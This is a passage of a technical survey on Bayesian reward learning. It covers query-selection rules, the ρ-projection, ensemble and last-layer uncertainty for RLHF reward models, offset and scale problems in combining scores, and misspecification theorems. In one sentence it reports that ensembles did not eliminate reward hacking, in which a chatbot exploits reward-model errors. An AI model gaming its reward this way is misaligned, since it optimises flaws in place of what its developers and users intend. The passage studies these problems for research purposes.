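The method picks the pair of weights with the highest value of

p(w) p(w') [r(w, w') + r(w', w)]

where p is the posterior, and shows the user the best path for each. Whichever path the user rejects, the answer counts against weights that would have led to a costly mistake.

Wilde and co-authors had earlier grouped weights by their optimal path and chosen questions to rule out as many groups as possible. Here they report that learning can be slow with that rule, because in some problems no single answer affects more than a few groups.

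The ratio does not change if we multiply all costs by the same constant, but changes if we add a constant to the cost of every path. If a path costs 2 and the best one costs 1, its regret is 2. Adding 100 to both costs lowers the regret to 1.01, although the choice between the paths is the same. Using the difference in cost would fix this but make the measure depend on scale. Dividing that difference by the range of possible costs removes both problems. Another weakness is that the factors p(w) and p(w') are posterior densities, which depend on the choice of parameters. Wilde and colleagues assume a uniform prior over their weights, which makes the density proportional to the likelihood. If the same belief were expressed in ln w, the formula could pick a different pair.

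They compared this rule with one that maximizes information about the weights, using 10 questions and 200 simulated runs per task. They scored each result by its path error, the extra cost of the learned path as a fraction of the lowest cost.

- In a driving task with four features, both rules did equally well overall, although the information rule had estimated the weights more accurately.
- With more features, the information rule had a median path error of about 0.05 after 10 questions, and its upper quartile still reached 0.2. With maximum regret, three quarters of the runs were close to zero after 8 questions.
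- The third task was a robot crossing a building with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after 5 questions. The information rule's mean error was still about 0.15 after 8.

Maximum regret's questions were also easier to answer in the driving tasks. In the first task, the simulated user picked the truly better path with an average probability of 0.94 under maximum regret and 0.84 under the information rule, because paths with a large regret differ a lot in cost. In these tasks, the information rule chose from pairs of random paths and maximum regret from pairs of optimal ones, but Wilde and colleagues report that giving the information rule optimal paths as well made no difference.

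They also tested whether a small error in one situation predicts a small error in another. In the first driving task, the path error had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error after the other car's starting position changed. The error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28 with that later path error. But in the building, neither error predicted how well the robot would do with other start and goal points, because learning about one route reveals little about other areas. A measure based on behaviour therefore needs to use the situations in which the agent will act.

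### The ρ-projection

One can also compare reward functions by the choices they predict between trajectories, which doesn't require finding an optimal policy for each draw. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, do this with the ρ-projection. For a demonstrated trajectory τ, they sample M other trajectories with the same start state and length, and compute

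ρ(τ) = exp(G(τ)) / [exp(G(τ)) + Σ exp(G(τ'))]

where G is the return and the sum runs over the M sampled trajectories. This is the probability that a noisily rational person with α = 1 would pick τ from the set. With K demonstrations, each reward function becomes a list of K such probabilities, and the distance between two reward functions is the straight-line distance between their lists. Balakrishnan and colleagues designed it to speed up the search for reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and others have since used it to measure agreement between rewards.

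Shaping adds γᴸΦ(s_L) − Φ(s0) to the return of a trajectory with L steps. All the trajectories start in the same state, so Φ(s0) cancels. If they also end in the same state, the other term cancels too and the projection is exact. It is also exact if both reward functions depend only on the current state, because the shaping between them must then be a constant, which adds the same amount to all trajectories of equal length. Otherwise, the projection merges shaped rewards only in the limit of long trajectories, and the length needed depends on the discount factor. For example, if the potentials of two end states differ by 10 and the trajectories have 50 steps, shaping changes the relative probability of the two trajectories by about 5% with γ = 0.9 and by a factor of about 400 with γ = 0.99.

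The projection distinguishes rewards that differ only in scale, because multiplying the returns changes the probabilities, as in any model of noisy choice with a fixed α. It also distinguishes rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, because it uses individual trajectories rather than averages over next states. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that it maps all policy-invariant reward functions to a single point if people choose trajectories with probability proportional to exp(G). This holds for reward functions that predict the same noisy behaviour, but not for those that share only their optimal policies, such as a reward and its double.

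### Choosing questions that make the draws agree

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave the choice of measure to the designer. She picks a function f(R, R') that says how well two reward functions agree about whatever she cares about. Ideally, the system would ask the questions that most improve the agreement between the learned reward and the true one. The true reward is unknown, so Ellis and colleagues put a second draw from the posterior in its place and maximize

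E[f(R, R')]

If f is the negative of a distance, this quantity is the negative of the pairwise spread, so the system chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in spread.

Done naively, this would require a new set of posterior draws for every possible answer to every candidate question, but Bayes' rule makes that unnecessary. After an answer q, the probability of R is multiplied by P(q | R)/P(q), and the same goes for R'. The expected agreement after the answer is therefore E[P(q | R) P(q | R') f(R, R')] / P(q)², where both draws come from the current posterior. Weighting each answer by its probability P(q) cancels one factor, which leaves

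expected agreement after the question = Σ E[P(q | R) P(q | R') f(R, R')] / P(q)

with the sum running over the possible answers. The system draws one set of reward functions, computes f once for each pair, and uses the same values for all candidate questions.

With the squared EPIC distance, or a squared STARC distance with L2 norms, it doesn't even need pairs. Writing z for the standardized reward, the best question is the one with the highest value of

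Σ ‖E[P(q | R) z]‖² / P(q)

This follows from the shortcut for squared distances, because the average of z·z' again splits into a product of averages.

Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of this rule. If f is the logarithm of the posterior density of R after the answer, its expected value is minus the posterior entropy. The entropy before the question is the same for all questions, so the rule picks the question with the highest information gain. But this f ignores R', so it doesn't measure agreement between two reward functions. A similar rule that does compare them sets f to 1 if R and R' are in the same class and 0 otherwise. This rule maximizes the expected value of Σp², where p is the probability of each class, while information gain about the class maximizes the expected value of Σp ln p. Both sums are highest when one class has all the probability.

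The rule looks only one question ahead. Ellis and colleagues cite a theorem that such a greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. The theorem requires that answers never reduce the expected agreement and that they have diminishing returns. They don't prove that any of the measures they test meets these conditions.

### The three experiments

The experiments test three versions of f. The first measures how well each of two reward functions predicts the choices that the other implies in a set of comparisons. The other two are the negatives of the EPIC distance and of the distance between ρ-projections. In each experiment, the system asks its questions in one domain and the designer wants to use the reward in another.

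| Experiment | Domain of the questions | Domain of use | Seeds | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 normally distributed features | 10 of the features take only values close to −1 or 1 | 50 | Prediction, ρ |
| Feeding robot | Sawyer arm | Jaco arm | 100 | Prediction, ρ, EPIC |
| Reddit comments | Forum on pet health | Forum on philosophy | 50 | Prediction, ρ |

The EPIC version ran only with the feeding robot, because EPIC needs individual transitions, which the other two data sets lack. For the robot, the unknown part of the reward was the position to which the arm should bring the spoon. For the comments, the reward was a weighted sum of features such as readability, sentiment and relevance to the original post. The comments were real, but in all three experiments simulated people with randomly drawn rewards answered the questions. About 95% of their answers agreed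 with those rewards.

In each experiment, every version tested beat information gain on every measure used. In the synthetic experiment, each version also did best on its own measure. In the experiment with Reddit comments, the prediction version ended up ahead even on the ρ-projection measure. Ellis and colleagues think the greedy approximation may explain this.

These results don't isolate the effect of measuring agreement, because the new rules had examples from the domain of use and information gain did not. Some of their advantage may come from knowing where the reward would apply, and an information-based rule could use that knowledge too. In the synthetic experiment, the altered features have almost exactly the same mean and variance as before, so the change of domain doesn't obviously make some weights matter more than others, and it isn't clear which answers were wasted when information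 gain chose the questions. The researchers scored the learned rewards with the same three measures that the rules optimize. They did not train policies on the rewards, so the experiments don't show how much the better questions would increase return.

### What information gain wastes

Ellis and colleagues argue that choosing questions by information gain is wasteful because many parameters give the same reward and many rewards give the same behaviour. The first reason is wrong for exact Bayesian updating, since information gain is the same whether it is computed over parameters, reward functions or classes of rewards that the data cannot distinguish. A system that uses information gain to choose comparisons between complete trajectories with the same start and end states therefore uses no questions to learn the potential.

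The second half is right when the answers reveal differences that don't matter for the intended use. Suppose a robot is unsure which of two routes a person prefers, and also whether the person likes cherries, which lie on both routes. It starts at 50/50 on each question, and the two are independent. The person answers correctly 80% of the time about routes and 95% about cherries.

| Question | Total information gain (nats) | Information about the route | Chance that two draws disagree about the route afterwards |
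|---|---|---|---|
| Which route? | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Do you like cherries? | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 |

The system asks the cherry question first because its answer is more reliable, which gives it the higher information gain. After one answer, another question about cherries would yield only 0.12 nats, so the system asks about the route next and has wasted only one question. But with 30 such irrelevant facts, it would ask 30 questions before its first one about the route. This may help explain why the information rule did worse in the tasks with more features in the experiments by Wilde and colleagues.

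The table also suggests keeping information gain but computing it for which route is better, or more generally for the class that matters for the use. This is easy when there are few classes and each contains many draws. When the classes form a continuum, every draw may fall in a different class, which makes the information harder to estimate. The rule by Ellis and colleagues needs only a value of f for each pair of draws, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on their criticism of information gain.

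### Comparisons with neural reward models

A more recent study, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), seems to favour information gain. (Biyik also co-authored the paper by Ellis and colleagues.) Zhou and Biyik train neural reward models on comparisons of short clips from 12 simulated control tasks. Their method tracks a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in the space of network weights, and they compare it with four other approximations, including ensembles of separately trained networks. Each system asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and they ran each task with 12 seeds.

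Three rules for choosing questions were tested. The first picks the question whose answer has the highest entropy under the average prediction. The second, the disagreement rule, counts each draw as a vote for the clip it rates higher and picks the question with the highest variance of votes, v(1 − v), where v is the share of votes for the first clip. The third picks the question with the highest information gain, which is the entropy of the answer under the average prediction minus its average entropy under the individual draws. The table compares the rules on three questions.

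| Probability that the person prefers clip 1, according to the draws | Entropy (nats) | Variance of votes | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% under all draws | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% under half, 49% under the rest | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 90% under half, 10% under the rest | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Only information gain picks the last question over the others. The entropy rule doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the reward from noise in the person's answers, and the disagreement rule doesn't account for how strongly the draws disagree.

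Zhou and Biyik report that choosing questions by information gain did at least as well as asking at random for all five methods, and that no other selection rule did. The advantage looks smaller in their significance tests. It was large and clear for ensembles. For their own method it was slight (p = 0.077), and they conclude that choosing questions did about as well as asking at random. With dropout, which approximates a posterior by switching off random parts of a network, chosen questions did slightly worse than random ones on average. When they replaced the simulated answers with judgments from crowd workers, choosing questions improved none of the five methods.

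The study doesn't contradict Ellis and colleagues, because it didn't test any rule based on behaviour. It also scored the reward models by how well they predicted further answers to the same kind of question. Everything the answers can reveal is relevant to that score, so choosing questions by information gain wastes few questions.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, reached a different conclusion about the rules themselves. They trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them by true return, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. These are the results for ensembles on their five main tasks.

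| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Shin and colleagues recommend disagreement because it came first in three of the five tasks. Information gain has the higher average, 102 against 98, but this is entirely due to the kitchen task. Each figure is an average over only three seeds, so neither comparison is strong evidence. The simulated answers may also have favoured disagreement, because the simulated person always chose the clip with the higher return. If the answers contain no errors and the model assumes none, information gain depends only on the share of votes, and both rules pick the same question. The model in this study did assume errors, so information gain undervalued questions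 about clips with similar returns.

Shin and colleagues also found that return can be a poor test of a learned reward. In a hopping-robot task, policies trained from recorded data scored 1,193 when every transition had the same reward and 1,152 with the true reward. The recorded behaviour was good enough that the reward made little difference. Zhou and Biyik trained policies from recorded data too, partly with the same simulated robots, and found that the reward models from all their methods led to similar returns. That similarity is therefore weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't affect behaviour.

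## Disagreement among reward models of language models

Chatbot developers often learn a reward function from comparisons of whole answers. A person sees a prompt x with two answers, y and y', and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced, learns to give each answer a score r(x, y). Developers then train the chatbot to favour answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

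The scores usually come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model with α fixed at 1 and r(x, y) and r(x, y') in place of the two returns. The probability that a person prefers y to y' then depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding a constant C(x), which can be chosen freely for each prompt, shifts both scores equally and changes no preference probability. This is potential shaping in a task with one decision, where the prompt is the start state, the answer is the action, and the potential is −C(x) at the start and zero at the end. In the two-action example, C(x) would change u but not D.

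*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers having people compare answers to different prompts, not just to the same prompt. Enough of these comparisons would determine the differences between the constants added to each prompt's rewards, leaving only one constant undetermined. But a chatbot only chooses between answers to the prompt it has received, so the constants don't affect its choice.

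### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large reward model, so researchers approximate it. The most common method is an ensemble. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a random new output layer, and fine-tuned it on its own random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice. They treated the copies as draws from the posterior.

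A cheaper method is a Bayesian last layer. The designer takes the list of features z that the network computes for an answer, sets the score to θ·z, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over θ only. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) tests, the covariance matrix of θ is the inverse of

H = λI + Σ (z − z')(z − z')ᵀ

where λ is the precision of the prior, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the comparisons. Laplace-LoRA, which *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes, extends the same idea to small trainable adapters inside the network.

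The formula for H shows that comparisons don't reduce uncertainty about the free constant. Suppose one feature describes only the prompt and equals 1 for both answers, and the other equals 1 for answer 1 and 0 for answer 2. With λ = 1 and 99 comparisons of these answers, H has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance of the score is 1.01 for answer 1 and 1 for answer 2, but the variance of the difference between the scores is only 0.01. More comparisons cannot bring either score's variance below 1, because the prompt's feature cancels in every difference.

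*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers reward weights from a language model's behaviour and uses the variance of the posterior over those weights to measure non-identifiability. In this example that variance is 1.01, and 99% of it is variance in a constant that can't affect the choice.

### Combining raw scores

Designers often use ensembles to make training more cautious. If the models disagree about an answer, they lower its score, for example by using the lowest score any model gives it. Suppose three models score two answers as follows.

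| Model | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C | −5 | −4 | −1 |

The minimum is −5 for answer 1 and −4 for answer 2, so the cautious choice seems to be answer 2. Adding 10 to both of model C's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but the minimum becomes 0 for answer 1 and −2 for answer 2, which reverses the choice. Other rules have the same problem.

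| Rule | Choice with the original scores | After adding 7 to model C | After adding 10 to model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |
| Median | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 1 |
| Mean | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 |

Only the mean is safe, because a constant added to one model's scores raises the mean of every answer by the same amount.

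The diagnosis comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, who point out that the median and minimum are meaningless if different models choose different values of C(x). As a remedy, they add a small multiple of

(r(x, y) + r(x, y'))²

to the training loss. For a prompt with a single pair of answers, this penalty is zero when the scores are D/2 and −D/2, so it selects one of the normal forms used earlier. If people compare three answers to the same prompt with each other, the penalty can vanish only if all three scores are zero. It then also shrinks the differences, which is a reason to keep it small.

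Centring removes accidental offsets, but the choice of centre can still change which answer wins. If we subtract each model's average over the two answers, the minimum is −0.5 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 2, so answer 1 wins. If we instead subtract each model's score for answer 2, the minimum is −1 for answer 1 and 0 for answer 2, so answer 2 wins. Worst-case returns depended on the choice of representative in the same way in the toy problem of Liu and colleagues. The second convention makes sense if the chatbot would otherwise have given answer 2, because −1 is then the worst plausible change from switching to answer 1. More generally, one can subtract each model's average score over the current chatbot's answers, so that the minimum measures the worst-case improvement on current behaviour.

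Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the accuracy of the largest models had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. Offsets can't explain this disagreement, since they don't affect which answer a model ranks first.

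They then used ensembles of five to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model preferred the ensemble's pick to an ordinary summary 90% of the time if the members came from different pretraining runs and 87.3% if they differed only in fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single model's pick. These ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum did worse than the other rules. Offsets probably don't explain this, because the scores were already centred. No ensemble eliminated reward hacking, in which the chatbot exploits errors in the reward model, because the members shared some of their errors.

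### How much of the disagreement is offset

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured both kinds of variance in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024). The figures here come from the paper's October 2026 revision. Ten reward models scored preferred and rejected answers from four sets of test prompts, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. For each preferred answer, the researchers computed the variance across the ten models of its score and of the difference between its score and the rejected answer's.

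| Quantity | Median variance, lowest to highest of the four sets |
|---|---|
| Score of the preferred answer | 3.81 to 5.14 |
| Difference from the rejected answer | 0.01 to 1.38 |

If the errors in the two scores were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single score, or at least 7.6. The highest median is 18% of 7.6, and the lowest is about 0.1%. Most of the raw disagreement is therefore common to both answers and irrelevant to the choice between them.

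Banerjee and colleagues are right that some real disagreement remains, because models that differed only by offsets would agree exactly on the difference in reward between two answers. How much the disagreement matters depends on the test set. A variance of 1.38 is a standard deviation of 1.17, enough to move a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.76, while a variance of 0.01 would move it only to 0.52. Some of this variance may come from models that rank the answers identically but assign larger or smaller reward differences between them.

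The ten models are linear output layers on one shared network, which the researchers froze before training the layers for half a pass through the data. The comparisons provide no training signal in directions where two answers to the same prompt never differ, so much of the raw variance probably comes from the layers' random starting weights. Because the layers share a network, the variance of differences does not include uncertainty about the network's features.

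### Scale under a KL penalty

EPIC and STARC distances would remove the offsets, but they would also remove the scale, which RLHF usually needs. Developers don't train the chatbot to maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the chatbot before this stage of training. For each prompt, the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref)

where D is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Let π\* be the policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and let Z be the sum of these terms over all answers. Substituting r = β ln(Zπ\*/π_ref) into the objective turns it into

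β ln Z − β D(π‖π\*)

Relative entropy is never negative, so the best policy is π\*. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels, so the policy stays the same. Doubling r does change the policy, and has the same effect as halving β. For example, if the reference policy gives an answer 1% of the time, β is 1, and the answer scores 3 points more than each of the others, the optimal policy gives it 17% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 80%, although both reward functions rank all answers identically.

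Scale does not always matter. If the chatbot samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score, doubling all the scores of a single reward model doesn't change which answer it returns. The training algorithm GRPO, in its original form, also removes the scale by dividing the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. But scale still matters when the designer averages several models' scores before choosing an answer or dividing by the standard deviation, as it does when she adds several objectives. In the example above, multiplying model C's scores by 10 would give answer 2 the highest mean score.

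The rewritten objective also gives a measure of spread suited to this use. If the true reward is R and the designer trains on R', she loses exactly β D(π'\*‖π\*), where π'\* and π\* are the optimal policies for R' and R. Averaging this loss over pairs of posterior draws gives the expected loss from training on one draw when another is the true reward. This expected loss depends on the scale of the rewards but not on their offsets. For the three models above, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, it is 0.41 points, whatever constant we add to model C.

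### Penalizing uncertain answers

Some recent methods build the uncertainty into the reward itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of an answer's score downwards but pays β times the relative entropy for doing so. The worst case is an effective score of

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where the expectation is over the models. For a Gaussian this is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β goes to zero, so the formula covers several rules that researchers had proposed separately.

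It also has the same problem with offsets as they do. With β = 1, the three models give effective scores of −3.91 for answer 1 and −3.03 for answer 2. Adding 10 to model C's scores changes these to 1.09 and −0.91, which reverses the choice. Because the adversary treats each answer separately, it can assume a low offset for one answer and a high offset for another, even though both belong to the same prompt.

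In a very large ensemble, offsets that are independent of everything else would do no harm, because they would add the same variance to every answer's score. Real ensembles are small, so the offsets can correlate by chance with the rest of the score. If the offsets have a variance of 4 and the rest of an answer's score has a variance of 1, these correlations change the estimated variance in a five-model ensemble by about 2 in either direction, which is twice the variance the designer wants to measure.

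Banerjee and colleagues take a different route. They ask which limit on the change in policy minimizes the risk of ending up worse than the reference policy. If the errors in the scores are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ and the change is small, they prove that the limit should apply to dᵀΣd, where d is the vector of changes in the answers' probabilities. For each prompt the entries of d add up to zero, so offsets cancel. But their algorithm, RAPO, keeps only the diagonal of Σ and replaces each score by

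(r(x, y) − c(x)) / σ²(x, y)

where σ² is the variance of that answer's raw score across the models and c(x) is a weighted average score for the prompt. Subtracting c(x) removes any constant that the average score contains, but σ² still includes the variance of the offsets. If two answers have variances of 0.1 and 1, RAPO weights them 10 to 1. Independent offsets with a variance of 4 raise the variances to 4.1 and 5, and the weights become almost equal.

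*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives the optimal policy for a related problem as proportional to π_ref exp(r/(βσ²)), without subtracting a constant from r. Without that subtraction, adding the same amount to every score can change the policy. Suppose two answers have equal scores, variances of 1 and 4, and equal reference probabilities, with β = 1. If both scores are 0, this policy gives each answer half the time. If both are 4, it gives the more certain answer 95% of the time. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one should also be divided by σ², and including it makes the policy invariant to such shifts again.

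RAPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. Across five limits on the size of the policy change, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters had a 5% to 7% chance of doing worse than the reference policy when trained with RAPO, compared with 28% to 64% with ordinary training. For a smaller chatbot, the ranges were 15% to 25% with RAPO and 16% to 38% with ordinary training. The experiments used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, in place of the true reward. The ensemble had 20 output layers, which on average agreed with only 58.6% of held-out human choices, and its training loss did not centre the scores. Repeating the experiment with centred scores would show whether offsets had weakened the method.

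### What other recent measures respond to

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty, all of which give each answer a score and a standard deviation. For its two ensemble methods it adopts the centring penalty, which it calls crucial and often overlooked. The Bayesian last layer has no such penalty. In the example with 99 comparisons, suppose answer 1 scores 0.5 more than answer 2, which is five standard deviations of the difference. Under the posterior, answer 1 almost certainly has the higher reward. But *RewardUQ* computes bounds on the preference probability by combining the high end of one answer's interval with the low end of the other's. With intervals of one standard deviation, the bounds are 0.18 and 0.92. Using the variance of the difference would give 0.60 and 0.65.

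The Bayesian last layer still ranked highest in most of the paper's settings, though an ensemble beat it on one data set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The paper's calibration test penalizes bounds only for being too narrow, so it wouldn't detect bounds widened by offsets. Its ranking score penalizes wide bounds indirectly, by rewarding correct predictions whose intervals don't overlap.

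Several other papers from 2026 attach uncertainty to different quantities.

- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates an interval for each answer's score and guarantees how often it covers the true value. Comparisons alone don't define a true value for a single score, so such a guarantee needs a zero point from elsewhere, such as ratings.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that are unlike the chatbot's typical ones. A constant in the score doesn't affect which answer wins. The penalty is invariant only if it doesn't come from the spread of raw scores.
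- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) learns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, but the standard deviation describes variation in people's preferences, which more data wouldn't remove. Its likelihood depends on the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation. Offsets cancel, but so does the scale, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the ratio unchanged.
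- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, discusses confidence intervals for reward contrasts, meaning differences between rewards. For answers to the same prompt, these are invariant to offsets and keep the scale. The survey also lists the value of a policy as a possible target. That value does depend on offsets, but the difference in value between two policies doesn't.

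Gleave and Irving had already avoided offsets in 2022 by measuring the variance of the predicted preference probability instead of the score. They tested it on synthetic labels from a reward model trained on the full data set, so they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between this variance and the ensemble's actual error was at most 0.36, and training the ensemble on comparisons chosen by this variance worked no better than training it on randomly chosen ones. So a variance unaffected by offsets can still be a poor predictor of the reward model's errors.

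## When a narrow reward posterior is wrong

Measures of spread compare posterior samples with each other, not with the true reward, so they can't show whether the posterior has concentrated on the wrong equivalence class.

Suppose action 2 is better than action 1 by one point, so D = −1. A system asks a person 500 times which action is better and always lists action 1 first. She favours whichever option is listed first, as if it were worth 2 points more than it is. Her answers therefore look like those of an unbiased person with D = 1, who picks action 1 73% of the time. If the system assumes she is unbiased, it ends up with belief A, in which D has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior is almost certain of the wrong class, and more questions would narrow it without correcting it.

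A designer who checks the coverage of only r1 and r2 would miss this error and conclude that the posterior is well calibrated. A posterior is calibrated if its 95% credible intervals contain the truth 95% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. In belief A, the 95% interval for r1 runs from −19.1 to 20.1. The person's habit shifts r1 by only one point, so if the true u comes from the prior, this interval still covers the true r1 94.9% of the time, and the same is true for r2. But the interval for D runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and the true D is 20 standard deviations from the mean.

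### How far off the learned reward can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a model of the human as a function from reward functions to policies. The person behaves according to g, but the learner assumes f. With unlimited data, the learner sees the person's whole policy and picks a reward function that would produce this policy under f. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

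- If f(R1) = g(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart, so the learned reward is always within ε of the true one.
- If f(R1) = f(R2), then R1 and R2 are at most ε apart, so the learner would also do well if f were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour it can't explain.
- f and g are not the same function.

They measure distance with a STARC metric that runs from 0 to 1. The metric has its own discount factor and transition function, which should match those of the intended use.

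**Theorem (discount factor).** Suppose potential shaping never changes the policies that a model predicts. If the learner assumes one discount factor and the person uses another, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

**Theorem (transition function).** Suppose S'-redistribution never changes the policies that a model predicts. If the learner assumes one transition function and the person uses another, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

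Both theorems cover the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, and they hold however small the mistake is. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that any reward function could be the true one. The first also requires at least one state where the choice of action affects the next state.

**Why they hold.** Suppose first that the person's discount factor differs from the one in the distance. There is then a reward function R† that doesn't affect the person's behaviour but does affect how policies rank under the distance's discount factor. The person behaves identically under R† and −R†, which are at distance 1. The learner returns the same reward function in both cases, and by the triangle inequality it is at least 0.5 away from one of them. If the person's discount factor does match the distance, the learner's doesn't.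 The learner's own model then can't tell some R† from −R†, which violates the second condition. The argument for transition functions is the same. ∎

The two cases look different to a designer who measures spread. In the second case, reward functions that fit the data equally well disagree under the discount factor of the intended use, so the spread measured under that discount factor stays large unless her prior rules most of them out. But if the learner's discount factor is the intended one and only the person's differs, noisy demonstrations seem to identify the class completely, and the spread goes to zero, so she can't detect the error from it.

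For example, suppose a person can give up 28 points now to receive 30 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 30 points are worth 27, so the deal is worth −1 to her and she usually declines. The learner doesn't know either amount and assumes a discount factor of 0.95. It correctly infers that she values the deal at −1, but under the true reward the deal is worth 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.95. The learned reward and the true one therefore rank all policies in opposite orders, so they are at distance 1. The error in the deal's value is the difference between the discount factors times the later amount, or 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Even if the person's discount factor were 0.949, a later amount of more than 1,000 points could reverse the sign of a deal she values at −1.

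By Skalse and Abate's formula, rewards at distance 0.5 are separated by an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is therefore not quite as bad as they suggest when they call such rewards nearly orthogonal. But the example shows that the worst case can be much worse than 0.5.

The paper illustrates the second theorem with a grid whose floor may be slippery. On a slippery floor, an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function pays 1 for any move with a rightward component. Another pays −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Under both functions, the matching moves to the left have the same values with the signs reversed. If the floor is slippery, an attempt to move right is worth 1 on average under both functions. If it isn't,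 the second function rewards going left. A person who wrongly believes that the floor is slippery would go right under either function.

A third theorem covers small errors in the observed policy, whatever their cause. If a model's predicted policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can completely reverse the learned ranking, because a person who is almost indifferent behaves nearly the same whether D is slightly positive or slightly negative. Requiring a minimum size for the raw reward doesn't help, because adding a large shaping term to two tiny, opposite rewards makes both big enough to qualify. Requiring a minimum size for the canonical reward would rule out this construction.

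### When the errors are milder

All of these are worst cases over a very large set of reward functions. If the designer knows that no payment in the example exceeds 10 points, the wrong discount factor can change the value of a deal by at most 0.5, so it can only reverse close decisions. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward probably lies in such a restricted set, and the learner picks from that set, a guarantee for the set becomes probabilistic. They also point out that a wrong rationality coefficient is harmless in their setting because it only rescales the learned reward.

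*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Under its assumptions, each improvement in the human model makes the learned reward more accurate, and the same pattern appeared with a bias derived from real demonstrations. Skalse and Abate object that the paper measures error by the straight-line distance between raw rewards and assumes that a single reward function fits the data best. These choices leave out the equivalences between rewards that cause the problems in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

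In simulations, a wrong model of a person can do more damage than the person's irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a person is irrational with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption caused a loss much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

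*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple* (2022) finds that estimating the rationality coefficient is useful but can't always capture systematic bias. Learning the whole human model together with the reward is harder. Skalse and Abate's longer article cites Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that a learner which looks for the simplest joint explanation of a single data set always faces degenerate solutions.

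### Comparing the truth with the draws

A designer can test for overconfidence with the same distance that she uses to measure spread. Let R\* be the true reward, and let R and R' be independent draws from the posterior. The distance ratio is

E[d(R\*, R)] / E[d(R, R')]

where both averages also run over many simulated data sets.

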